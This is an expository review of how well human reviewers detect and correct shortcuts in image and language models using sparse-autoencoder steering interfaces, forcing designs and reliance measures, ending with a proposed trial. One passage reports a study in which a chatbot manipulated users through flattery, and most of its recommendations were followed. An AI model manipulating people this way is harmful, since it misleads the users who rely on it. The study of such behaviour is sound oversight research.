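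A reviewer who knows the right answer can correct a prediction without understanding the fault. One participant fixed the text task in four attempts without recognising the problem or finding the responsible feature. Another strengthened features related to bananas and cities until the model answered "Banana" and "Berlin". This corrected the output but didn't remove the text's influence. Without knowing the right answer, a reviewer wouldn't know which features to strengthen or when to stop.

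Only one of the eight understood that the slider rescaled an activation. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and another compared it to fine-tuning (training the model further). This confusion could matter because changing the weights would affect every later image, while the slider affects only the current run, so a reviewer might wrongly think they had repaired the model.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) included a comparison group, but participants could only view the model's internal state, not steer it. Eighty people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, and about half saw a chart of how strongly the model's internal activity leaned towards traits such as empathy and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily). Those who saw the chart trusted the chatbot more than those who didn't (5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13,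 p = 0.042). They weren't more confident that they could predict its unintended behaviour, and the chatbots they designed had similar traits to the other group's.

The difference in trust may not be real. It was the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers, and the change in trust over the conversation didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). But if it is real, a display of internal features can make people more trusting without changing what they do, so seeing how the model responds to a test is probably a more valuable part of a steering interface than the display.

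### What one successful test can establish

When removing a feature changes a prediction, the reviewer learns that the feature affected that output, but not whether the feature's label is right. A feature labelled "hospital tag" might instead respond to any bright writing on a scan, or to something else that tagged scans have in common. Removing it would change the diagnosis in each case, so a reviewer could mistake this change for confirmation of the label.

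It also doesn't show that other images behave the same way. A successful correction on one randomly picked image is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. Images a reviewer chooses because they clearly show a fault are even less informative about the rest. Three of the eight participants in Labarta and colleagues' study raised this concern.

Three participants also worried about side effects. For example, a feature that lets written words mislead CLIP might also help it recognise a street sign. One participant wanted a score for the whole model next to the slider, to judge whether "fixing this behavior locally" was "worth the global effects". Without one, the reviewer sees the improvement but not any harm the change does to the model's other predictions.

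A failed test is also hard to interpret. The model may store the same information in several places, as Muhumuza and Kalenzi suspected for corner text in X-rays, or in the part of its activity that the autoencoder doesn't capture. Autoencoders can also split one concept into several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour weren't always the best to steer, and suggests also including split features. A reviewer who removed only one of the split features could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

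### How few features respond

Most features don't have a clear effect when someone turns them up. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested 12,000 of the 49,152 features that an autoencoder had found in one layer of CLIP. They raised each feature until raising it further changed nothing, then measured how narrowly it pushed the model's predictions towards particular concepts. A feature that divided all the probability evenly among n concepts would score 1/n. With a cut-off of 0.10, or about ten concepts, only 1,322 features (11%) counted as steerable. About 100 of these pushed all the probability onto a single concept. Features below the cut-off had little effect or spread the probability widely, sometimes over thousands of concepts.

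The score measures focus, not meaning, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promoted two kinds of bird. It also measures the effect of strengthening a feature, while seven of the eight practitioners tested their suspicions by weakening features. The 11% therefore doesn't estimate how often removing a feature would change a prediction. Still, a reviewer who strengthens a randomly chosen feature should usually expect an unclear result.

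Joseph and colleagues also removed groups of features to see whether CLIP would stop relying on misleading cues. They chose features that were more active when the cue was present, which required labels for the cue. In the best of the 12 layers, this raised accuracy in the worst-performing group on Waterbirds only from 22.4% to 24.6%. Accuracy in that group reached 36.6% when they let the other groups lose up to four percentage points. The model was still wrong on most images in the worst-performing group, so most of its reliance on the background remained.

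Removing features worked better against misleading text. Accuracy on three sets of images with text written over them rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. But the defence removed 495 features at once and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 points. The practitioners had corrected the same version of CLIP on individual images, often in one or two attempts. The defence may not have needed to remove all 495 features, but the contrast suggests that correcting one image removes only a small part of the weakness.

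Evidence from driving is more encouraging. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers edited camera images to give a driving model a reason to stop, then identified the features that responded most. Strengthening those features directly also tended to change the braking as expected. This supports choosing features by how they respond to a controlled edit, although the result covers only the most responsive features.

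### Searching for features in a language model

Researchers can steer language models in much the same way. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. The interface uses autoencoders with 16,384 features for each of the model's 26 layers. The user types a concept, such as "plant", and the system finds features whose labels have a similar meaning. Another language model wrote those labels after reading passages that strongly activated each feature.

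ConceptViz then helps the user check the label. One chart compares how strongly each passage activates the feature with how well the passage fits the label. In one demonstration, a feature labelled as referring to plants also responded strongly to "plant" meaning a factory. The user can also enter new text to see whether the feature responds, or steer the feature and compare the model's outputs. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations, so unlike the SemanticLens slider, it can introduce a feature that wasn't active.

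The steering test in this demonstration was weak. The user asked the model to continue a sentence about walking into a beautiful garden, and strengthening the feature produced more botanical words. A garden already favours the botanical meaning of "plant", so the result couldn't show whether the feature represented vegetation or just the word. A sentence about a factory would have been more informative because it favours the word's other meaning.

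Twelve computer science students tried ConceptViz. They had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a topic of their choice. They gave the steering view an average rating of 4.58 out of 5 for letting them observe a feature's effect on the output. But Li, Wen and colleagues don't report how many students found a suitable feature, and they didn't compare ConceptViz with another tool. The ratings show that the students liked the interface, but the study doesn't establish whether their conclusions were right.

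The text that activates a feature may not reveal how the feature affects the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features from two Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score measured how well the words that activated a feature matched the words associated with its direction in the model. The output score measured how effectively strengthening the feature made the model produce those associated words. Few features scored highly on both. Features in the early layers mostly detected patterns in the input, while those in the later layers were more likely to influence the output.

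For example, one feature in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary". Steering it moderately had no visible effect, and steering it hard made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero, but strengthening it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. A reviewer who chose features from the passages that activated them would probably pick the layer 8 feature and overlook the one in layer 22.

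Choosing features by their output scores made steering more effective, raising the average number of relevant words in a short generated text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. An interface could show the output score next to each feature's label to help reviewers choose which features to test. But a feature with a low score could still matter, because it may detect a shortcut that later features act on.

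### Whether people judge feature labels correctly

Some published feature labels sound reasonable but are wrong in ways that a reviewer would struggle to notice. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled as web development instructions that responded to the programming language Dart, and another labelled "third-person singular verbs" that responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. New text written to match the original labels didn't activate either feature.

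People can use a feature's label accurately when the label is good. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features and predicted whether each would respond to a given passage. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of the 30 passages, and all three errors were among the 15 passages that activated a feature. But the researchers had drawn these features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so reviewers would probably do worse on a typical feature. Averaging also hides the mistakes of individual experts.

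Two other recent studies measured agreement with a computer's score instead of accuracy. In *C²R* (2026), three people's predictions about when features would respond matched a language model's 97.3% of the time. This supports using the language model in place of people, but both could be wrong about the same features. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated how plausible the interpretations of 40 features were. When their ratings and the system's scores were reduced to pass or fail, one researcher agreed with the system on 38 features and the other on 37. This result offers little reassurance, because a reviewer might accept a plausible interpretation too easily.

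None of these studies gave people a plausible but wrong label for a feature to see whether they would reject it after steering that feature. That would be the most relevant test for over-trust, because steering is supposed to expose explanations that sound right but are wrong.

### Removing features from a whole classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that people can identify and remove a shortcut through internal features. Its method, SHIFT, removes features from the model for every input, so its success doesn't depend on a single example.

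Researchers used a small language model (70 million parameters) to train a classifier that told professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the classifier on held-out biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so gender no longer predicted the label.

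Marks and colleagues estimated how much removing each feature would change the classifier's performance to find the features that mattered. They measured the gradient at ten points between the feature's normal activation and zero, which avoids underestimating an effect that levels off. For the invented tag with an attribution of only 0.004, averaging the gradient over ten points would give about 4.0, close to the real effect of removing the tag.

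This left 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the text that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to the person's profession and set those to zero. The table shows the results on the balanced biographies. "Gender match" is how often the classifier's answer corresponded to the person's gender, so 50% would mean that the answer no longer depended on gender.

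| Classifier | Correct profession | Gender match | Worst group's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features that the researchers picked by judgement nearly eliminated the shortcut without any additional labelled data. The classifier also did better for the worst group than it did after removing the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, which suggests that the researchers chose well. Retraining on the original, biased biographies brought its performance close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data, and it didn't go back to using gender.

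The method depends on features that people can understand. Marks and colleagues tried to do the same with individual neurons but gave up because they could make sense of almost none of them. The results also depend on the quality of the autoencoder. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for the subject and raised the worst group's accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% before any retraining. In another comparison, the ordinary autoencoder reached 48.6% and the specialised one 78.8%.

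Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove a shortcut without knowing in advance what it is. The experiment doesn't fully test this, because the researchers who judged the features had built the biased dataset and knew to look for gender. Features that promote words associated with women are also easy to recognise in a nurse's biography. Someone looking for an unfamiliar shortcut might keep features that contribute to it, or remove useful ones that look strange.

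Later work has mostly tried to take the person out of the process. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model to judge the features, and also tried selecting them automatically with gender labels. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, adopted automatic selection. Both measure success as the share of the lost accuracy that removing features restores:

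score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

For the human choices in the original experiment, this ratio would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the automatic version on a widely used autoencoder for Gemma 2 and got an average of 0.17 when removing ten features and 0.35 when removing 500. The models and datasets differ, so the gap doesn't prove that people choose better than the program.

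Chanin also found that the automatic score could fall as an autoencoder received more training, and recommended against using it to compare autoencoders. This doesn't undermine the original result, which is based on the classifier's accuracy on balanced biographies. But it means the automated follow-ups can't replace repeating the experiment with independent reviewers who don't know which shortcut to expect.

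## Designs that make reviewers check, and how to measure whether they do

Steering can expose a wrong explanation only if the reviewer tests it. The researchers who removed the gender shortcut judged 67 features one at a time, but some LinkQ users accepted answers without checking anything. Designers have tried to fix this by pushing people to check or by having software do more of the checking.

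### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is an interface feature that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. For example, a program might have a doctor enter a diagnosis before it shows its own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

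One forcing design had people answer first and then let them revise, another made them wait 30 seconds for the system's suggestion, and a third showed the suggestion only if they clicked. Two simpler designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
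| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. It also made no significant difference to performance across all meals. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that on meals where the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so they probably rejected slightly more good suggestions. On these rough figures, d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.5, so forcing seems to have made people a little better at telling good suggestions from bad, not just more suspicious.

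People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues also found that, when success meant getting both the ingredient and its replacement right, forcing mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking. But both this group and people who enjoy it less became much better at finding the ingredient, so the benefit may be broader.

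Newer results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three plans contained a planted error and two did not, so the study could measure wrongful rejection as well as over-reliance. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

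People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who answered the what-if question accepted the most. That difference was significant, but no forcing group differed significantly from the control group. Forcing didn't significantly increase wrongful rejection, which was highest in the control group. People found the what-if question more helpful, even though it had the worst results.

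In an adjusted analysis, however, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of reaching an accurate verdict, although their raw accuracy was the highest. The adjusted results reverse the raw ranking of all four groups. They also make faulty plans look easier to judge than sound ones, while the raw scores show the opposite. Accidentally coding accurate verdicts as errors would produce these reversals. If the researchers did that, the adjusted analysis is good evidence that looking for assumptions helped.

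Asking people for more effort doesn't always help. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example through flattery. People who received no warning followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations, and a warning at the right moment cut this to 53.7%. But when people also had to write a response to the warning, the study detected no improvement over giving no warning, though it had only 30 people per group. This would fit the finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people check more when checking takes little effort.

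Even with help, people rarely flagged the manipulation, though they could resist it without recognising it. That is enough for choosing a hotel, but a reviewer who distrusts a model without knowing why can't tell the program what to correct.

Other experiments suggest that the timing and form of the interruption matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that pauses reduced over-reliance when the program imposed them on people who had just reported high trust. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that questions from the system made people more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones, but warns that the added complexity could lead to under-reliance.

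All of these designs make people think about an output or a plan. A doctor who diagnosed every scan before seeing the tag classifier's answer would usually agree with it and learn nothing about the tag. To catch a shortcut, the reviewer would need to commit to a view about how the model reaches its answer, such as which parts of the scan should matter and what should happen to the answer if the tag were removed. The display could then show that this view is wrong. None of these studies tested such a design.

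### Measures of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Mishra and colleagues sorted the decisions in their used-car experiment into four kinds: following correct advice, overriding wrong advice, following wrong advice and overriding correct advice. If a study reports only how often people followed wrong advice, readers can't tell better judgement from general suspicion.

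In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities in images, first alone and then with a language model's advice. The researchers tested three ways of discouraging over-reliance, including a disclaimer and highlighting that showed the model's uncertainty. These methods reduced over-reliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. In some contexts, people even became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

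Some advice would have been right even if the person had ignored it. Two newer measures, which Raees and Papangelis trace to work from 2023, therefore count only cases where the person's first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

relative AI reliance = (switched to correct advice) / (wrong at first, advice correct)

relative self-reliance = (kept own correct answer) / (right at first, advice wrong)

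*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses two measures of how people respond to AI advice, along with their accuracy on all the questions where they and the AI initially disagreed. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch when the advice is correct. Someone who switches on 12 of 20 such questions scores 60%. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start with the right answer keep it when the advice is wrong. Someone who keeps it on seven of ten such questions scores 70%. A person who followed all advice would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

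These measures improve on trust questionnaires, but they are unsuitable for testing whether reviewers catch shortcuts. When a doctor and the tag classifier both correctly call a tagged scan "diseased", there is no disagreement to score, even though the classifier's reason is wrong.

Twenty of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis required people, in at least part of the study, to answer before seeing the advice. This is one of the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. It may make people more careful than they would be with an ordinary interface, so these experiments could underestimate how much people over-rely on advice in everyday use.

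### Showing the evidence before the answer

Another approach is to make discrepancies easier to find. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a visual analytics system for food scientists who question a chatbot about foods, chemicals and diseases. The chatbot takes facts from a knowledge graph that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. An answer can be wrong because the chatbot retrieved the wrong facts or misread them, or because the graph itself contains an error.

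The researchers first watched five students use a plain chat window with tables of the retrieved facts. They had planted errors and warned the students that mistakes were possible. Students tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for facts that agreed with it. One stopped after checking "a couple of strings of information".

VArify reverses this order. It first summarises the retrieved facts, then shows the answer only after the user ticks a box confirming that they have reviewed the summary and checked the graph. The graph arranges diseases, chemicals and foods in three columns, so the user can follow a link from a food through a chemical to a disease. Clicking a food in the answer highlights it in the graph, and each link taken from a paper opens the sentence it came from. The user can also correct what the system searched for and generate a new answer.

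Six food-science researchers tried the system, this time without planted errors. One wondered why so few foods had links to heart disease and found that the system had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. The same researcher doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, opened the source and found that scientists had injected the curcumin in an experiment. Another noticed that honey appeared in the answer but not in the graph.

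These are good examples of people finding the reason for an error as well as the error itself. The compulsory step was less successful. One participant found it confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. A language model writes the summary, so the reviewer may miss anything it leaves out. Lee and colleagues say their study doesn't show that over-reliance fell, and they call for a controlled comparison with planted errors.

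They also point out that users have no cue when relevant information is both missing from the display and unfamiliar to them. The people who made the best discoveries already had expectations about food. A reviewer who knows nothing about hospital tags and whose display doesn't show them would have nothing to compare.

### Giving the search to software

Software can search for patterns that a reviewer would never think to test. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) did this for text classifiers. In one of its tasks, a model must classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Models can learn to answer "contradiction" when the second sentence contains a word such as "never", without working out what the sentences mean.

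UNMASK works in four stages:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The system repairs faulty code, merges duplicates and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. It screens each pattern by looking at examples where the pattern and the correct label disagree.
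4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the system measures whether the classifier's prediction changes.

The screening stage compares two rates. If a pattern is associated with label k:

r_present = share predicted as k, among examples that have the pattern but whose correct label is not k

r_absent = share predicted as k, among comparison examples without the pattern

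z = (r_present − r_absent) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_present + 1/n_absent)]

Here p is the share predicted as k in both groups combined, and the n values are the group sizes. In the hospital example, the tag classifier labels all 25 healthy tagged scans "diseased" and none of the 475 healthy untagged ones. The rates are therefore 1 and 0, and z is about 22, far above the threshold of about 1.6 for significance at the 5% level. The screen needs some counterexamples, because if no healthy patient had a tag, there would be no scans from which to calculate r_present.

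A high z still doesn't prove that the pattern caused the predictions, because something else might usually accompany it. This is why the last stage edits the text. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, a second language model checks that the correct label still applies, and the system calculates:

Δp = probability of k after the edit − probability of k before the edit

If Δp is clearly negative on average, removing the pattern made the model less likely to predict k, so UNMASK classifies the pattern as a shortcut.

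On the sentence task, this test confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two language models from around 2019 whose shortcuts researchers already knew fairly well. One pattern raised the odds of "contradiction" tenfold in the data, but neither model relied on it, so a reviewer who saw only the correlations would have mistaken it for a shortcut.

The patterns can also define groups for retraining. The best method raised BERT's accuracy from about 52% to 65% on a test designed to expose these shortcuts, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary examples. On toxic comment classification, BERT's accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with groups labelled by hand.

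To check for false alarms, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the system on film reviews classified as positive or negative. It tested 13 patterns that were strongly associated with a label and confirmed none as shortcuts. This is the correct result, because words like "excellent" express the opinion that the model is supposed to detect. The check covered only one model and one training run, but most studies of human reviewers have no such control.

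The edits are a weak point. A human audit found that 94 of 100 preserved the correct label. In the other six, a change in the model's prediction might have been appropriate. An edit can also alter more than its target, and the system often removes several patterns together, so Δp may exaggerate the effect of any one of them. Patterns must also be simple enough to write as code, which excludes many shortcuts based on topic or style.

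UNMASK needs no human labels, but it still needs human judgement. One of the ten patterns it confirmed in the toxicity classifiers was derogatory language, which seems like a good reason to call a comment toxic. Someone who knows what the classifiers are for should review the confirmed patterns before retraining.

That person also has to decide which mistakes are worse, because a statistical test can't determine that. With one retraining method, using the groups found by UNMASK instead of groups based on simple word statistics made the classifier better at recognising harmless comments about all eight identity groups, but worse at catching toxic comments about each of them.

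This seems like a sensible way to divide the work in a steering interface. Software would propose and test patterns, then show the reviewer a short list of those the model demonstrably relies on, with edited examples. The reviewer would decide which are legitimate, and would have much less need to suspect the right shortcut in advance. But no reviewers used UNMASK in the study, so we don't know whether they would judge its list well.

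### Whether a justification helps people spot errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure whether a language model's written justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They call this error verifiability. A rater first judges an answer without its justification, and then a rater judges it with the justification. The measure divides the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the first judgement was right:

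v_bal = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Each v is the share of correct judgements in one group once the rater can read the justification. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time. But that rater scores 1 in the two groups of right answers and 0 in the two groups of wrong ones, so v_bal is 0.5, the same as guessing. The measure also gives answers the rater misjudged at first as much weight as those the rater judged correctly, and the misjudged answers are where a justification can help most.

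In a study with 19 undergraduates and 40 competition-level maths answers, the students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, too small to be evidence that justifications hurt accuracy, but there is also no sign that they helped.

For the larger experiments, Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters. These raters agreed only moderately with the students, so the results may not fully apply to people. Training that made models much more accurate barely changed v_bal. Across seven models, the newest from 2025, the more accurate ones tended to have lower v_bal, mainly because raters were worse at spotting their wrong answers.

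The researchers suspect that some training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. That's plausible, but stronger models also tend to make their mistakes on harder questions, where mistakes are harder to spot whatever explanation the model gives. Sorting answers by the rater's first judgement only partly controls for question difficulty.

Two methods that added outside information helped, but changing the style of the justifications or making them express confidence more accurately didn't. For maths, the system compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to expose inconsistencies. For factual questions, it used an external fact-check. This suggests that designers of steering interfaces should put less effort into presentation and more into showing reviewers something they couldn't otherwise know, such as the prediction after the tag is erased.

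A good verifiability score wouldn't show that reviewers can find shortcuts, because verifiability concerns whether an answer is right, and a model can reach a right answer through a shortcut. But the measure would be easy to adapt. Reviewers would judge whether a whole model is sound, first without the display and then with it, and the score would give faulty and sound models equal weight.

### How an interface can catch more faults and make judgement worse

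In an invented example, reviewers judge 100 models, of which 20 rely on a shortcut and 80 are sound.

| | Without the interface | With the interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty models flagged | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Sound models flagged | 8 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct verdicts | 82 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Flags that are right | 56% | 30% |
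| d′ | 1.28 | 0.78 |

The last row uses the same formula as before. Without the interface, d′ = z(0.50) − z(0.10) = 0 + 1.28 = 1.28. With the interface, d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.40) = 0.524 + 0.253 ≈ 0.78.

The interface would look like an improvement if we counted only the faulty models. A hospital might accept the extra false alarms if missing a faulty model is more than six times as bad as flagging a sound one (24 more false alarms for four more hits). But if the usual assumptions behind d′ hold, reviewers without the interface could catch the same 14 faulty models by being more suspicious, while flagging about 18 sound ones instead of 32.

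Approved models are hardly safer with the interface either. Six of the 54 models that reviewers approve with it are faulty (11%), compared with ten of 82 without it (12%).

The reviewers could easily feel that they had improved, because they found four more real shortcuts and the display gave them something visible to point to each time they flagged a model. But a bright hospital tag looks just as suspicious on a sound model, and nobody tells them which 32 flags were wrong. Their accuracy fell from 82% to 62%, so if their average confidence in their verdicts rose from 65% to 80%, they would have gone from underconfident to overconfident. They may become surer still if they then correct the flagged models and see tidier heatmaps.

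### What an adequate trial would look like

Few published evaluations of these tools measured how well users performed, and each controlled experiment leaves out something important. A trial of the whole process would need models whose faults the researchers know but the reviewers don't.

Some of those models should have planted shortcuts, so that there is a clear right answer. The planted shortcuts should vary in visibility and strength, and should include faint ones like the blur and ones that change only some predictions. Other models should have shortcuts that arose naturally, because planted ones may be unusually clear-cut. A separate team could identify the natural shortcuts beforehand by altering inputs and testing the models on data from other sources.

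Some of the sound models should be trained on data that contains a tag or watermark unrelated to the label, so that the display has something conspicuous to highlight. Because no team can prove that a model has no shortcuts, researchers should test any unexpected shortcut that a reviewer names in a supposedly sound model before they count it as a false alarm.

The reviewers should be the kind of people who would use the interface at work. Their instructions should ask whether each model is fit for its stated purpose and why, without saying what to look for or how many models are faulty. The researchers would assign them at random to one of four arms:

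| Arm | What the reviewer can use |
| --- | --- |
| No explanation | Predictions, accuracy and a sorted grid of examples |
| Display only | The same, plus the explanations |
| Steering | The same, plus controls that correct the model |
| Inactive steering | The same controls, but the model never changes |

Comparing the first two arms would show whether the explanations help, and comparing the second and third would show what steering adds. The inactive controls would show how much confidence comes only from making corrections. All participants should have the same time, since a forcing design might otherwise appear to work only because it gives people more time to think.

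For each model, reviewers would give a verdict, name the feature they object to and rate their confidence. Those who can make corrections should rate their confidence again afterwards. Asking for a verdict before the display appears would show how the display changes reviewers' minds, but it could also make them more careful. To check for this, the researchers could ask only half the reviewers in each arm for an early verdict and compare the two halves.

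The main results would be the hit rate, the false alarm rate and d′, with a separate count of hits in which the reviewer named the right feature. Reviewers' confidence should be higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones, and their average confidence should match the share of verdicts that are correct.

The trial would have to be fairly large. In the invented example, a rise from 10 to 14 hits could easily be luck (p = 0.33 by Fisher's exact test). For an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 50% to 70%, each arm would need roughly 90 independent verdicts on faulty models, and more in practice because one reviewer's verdicts tend to be similar. The faulty models also need to include many different shortcuts, because a trial that used only hospital tags would mostly measure how well people spot hospital tags.

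Finally, the researchers would test every corrected model on held-out data that the reviewers never saw, including data from another source and, for planted shortcuts, cases with the cue erased or swapped. They should also run a version in which software accepts every suggested correction, to see whether the reviewers' choices helped. The sound models need the same tests, because a reviewer who changes a model that was already using the lungs properly may make it worse at finding disease.
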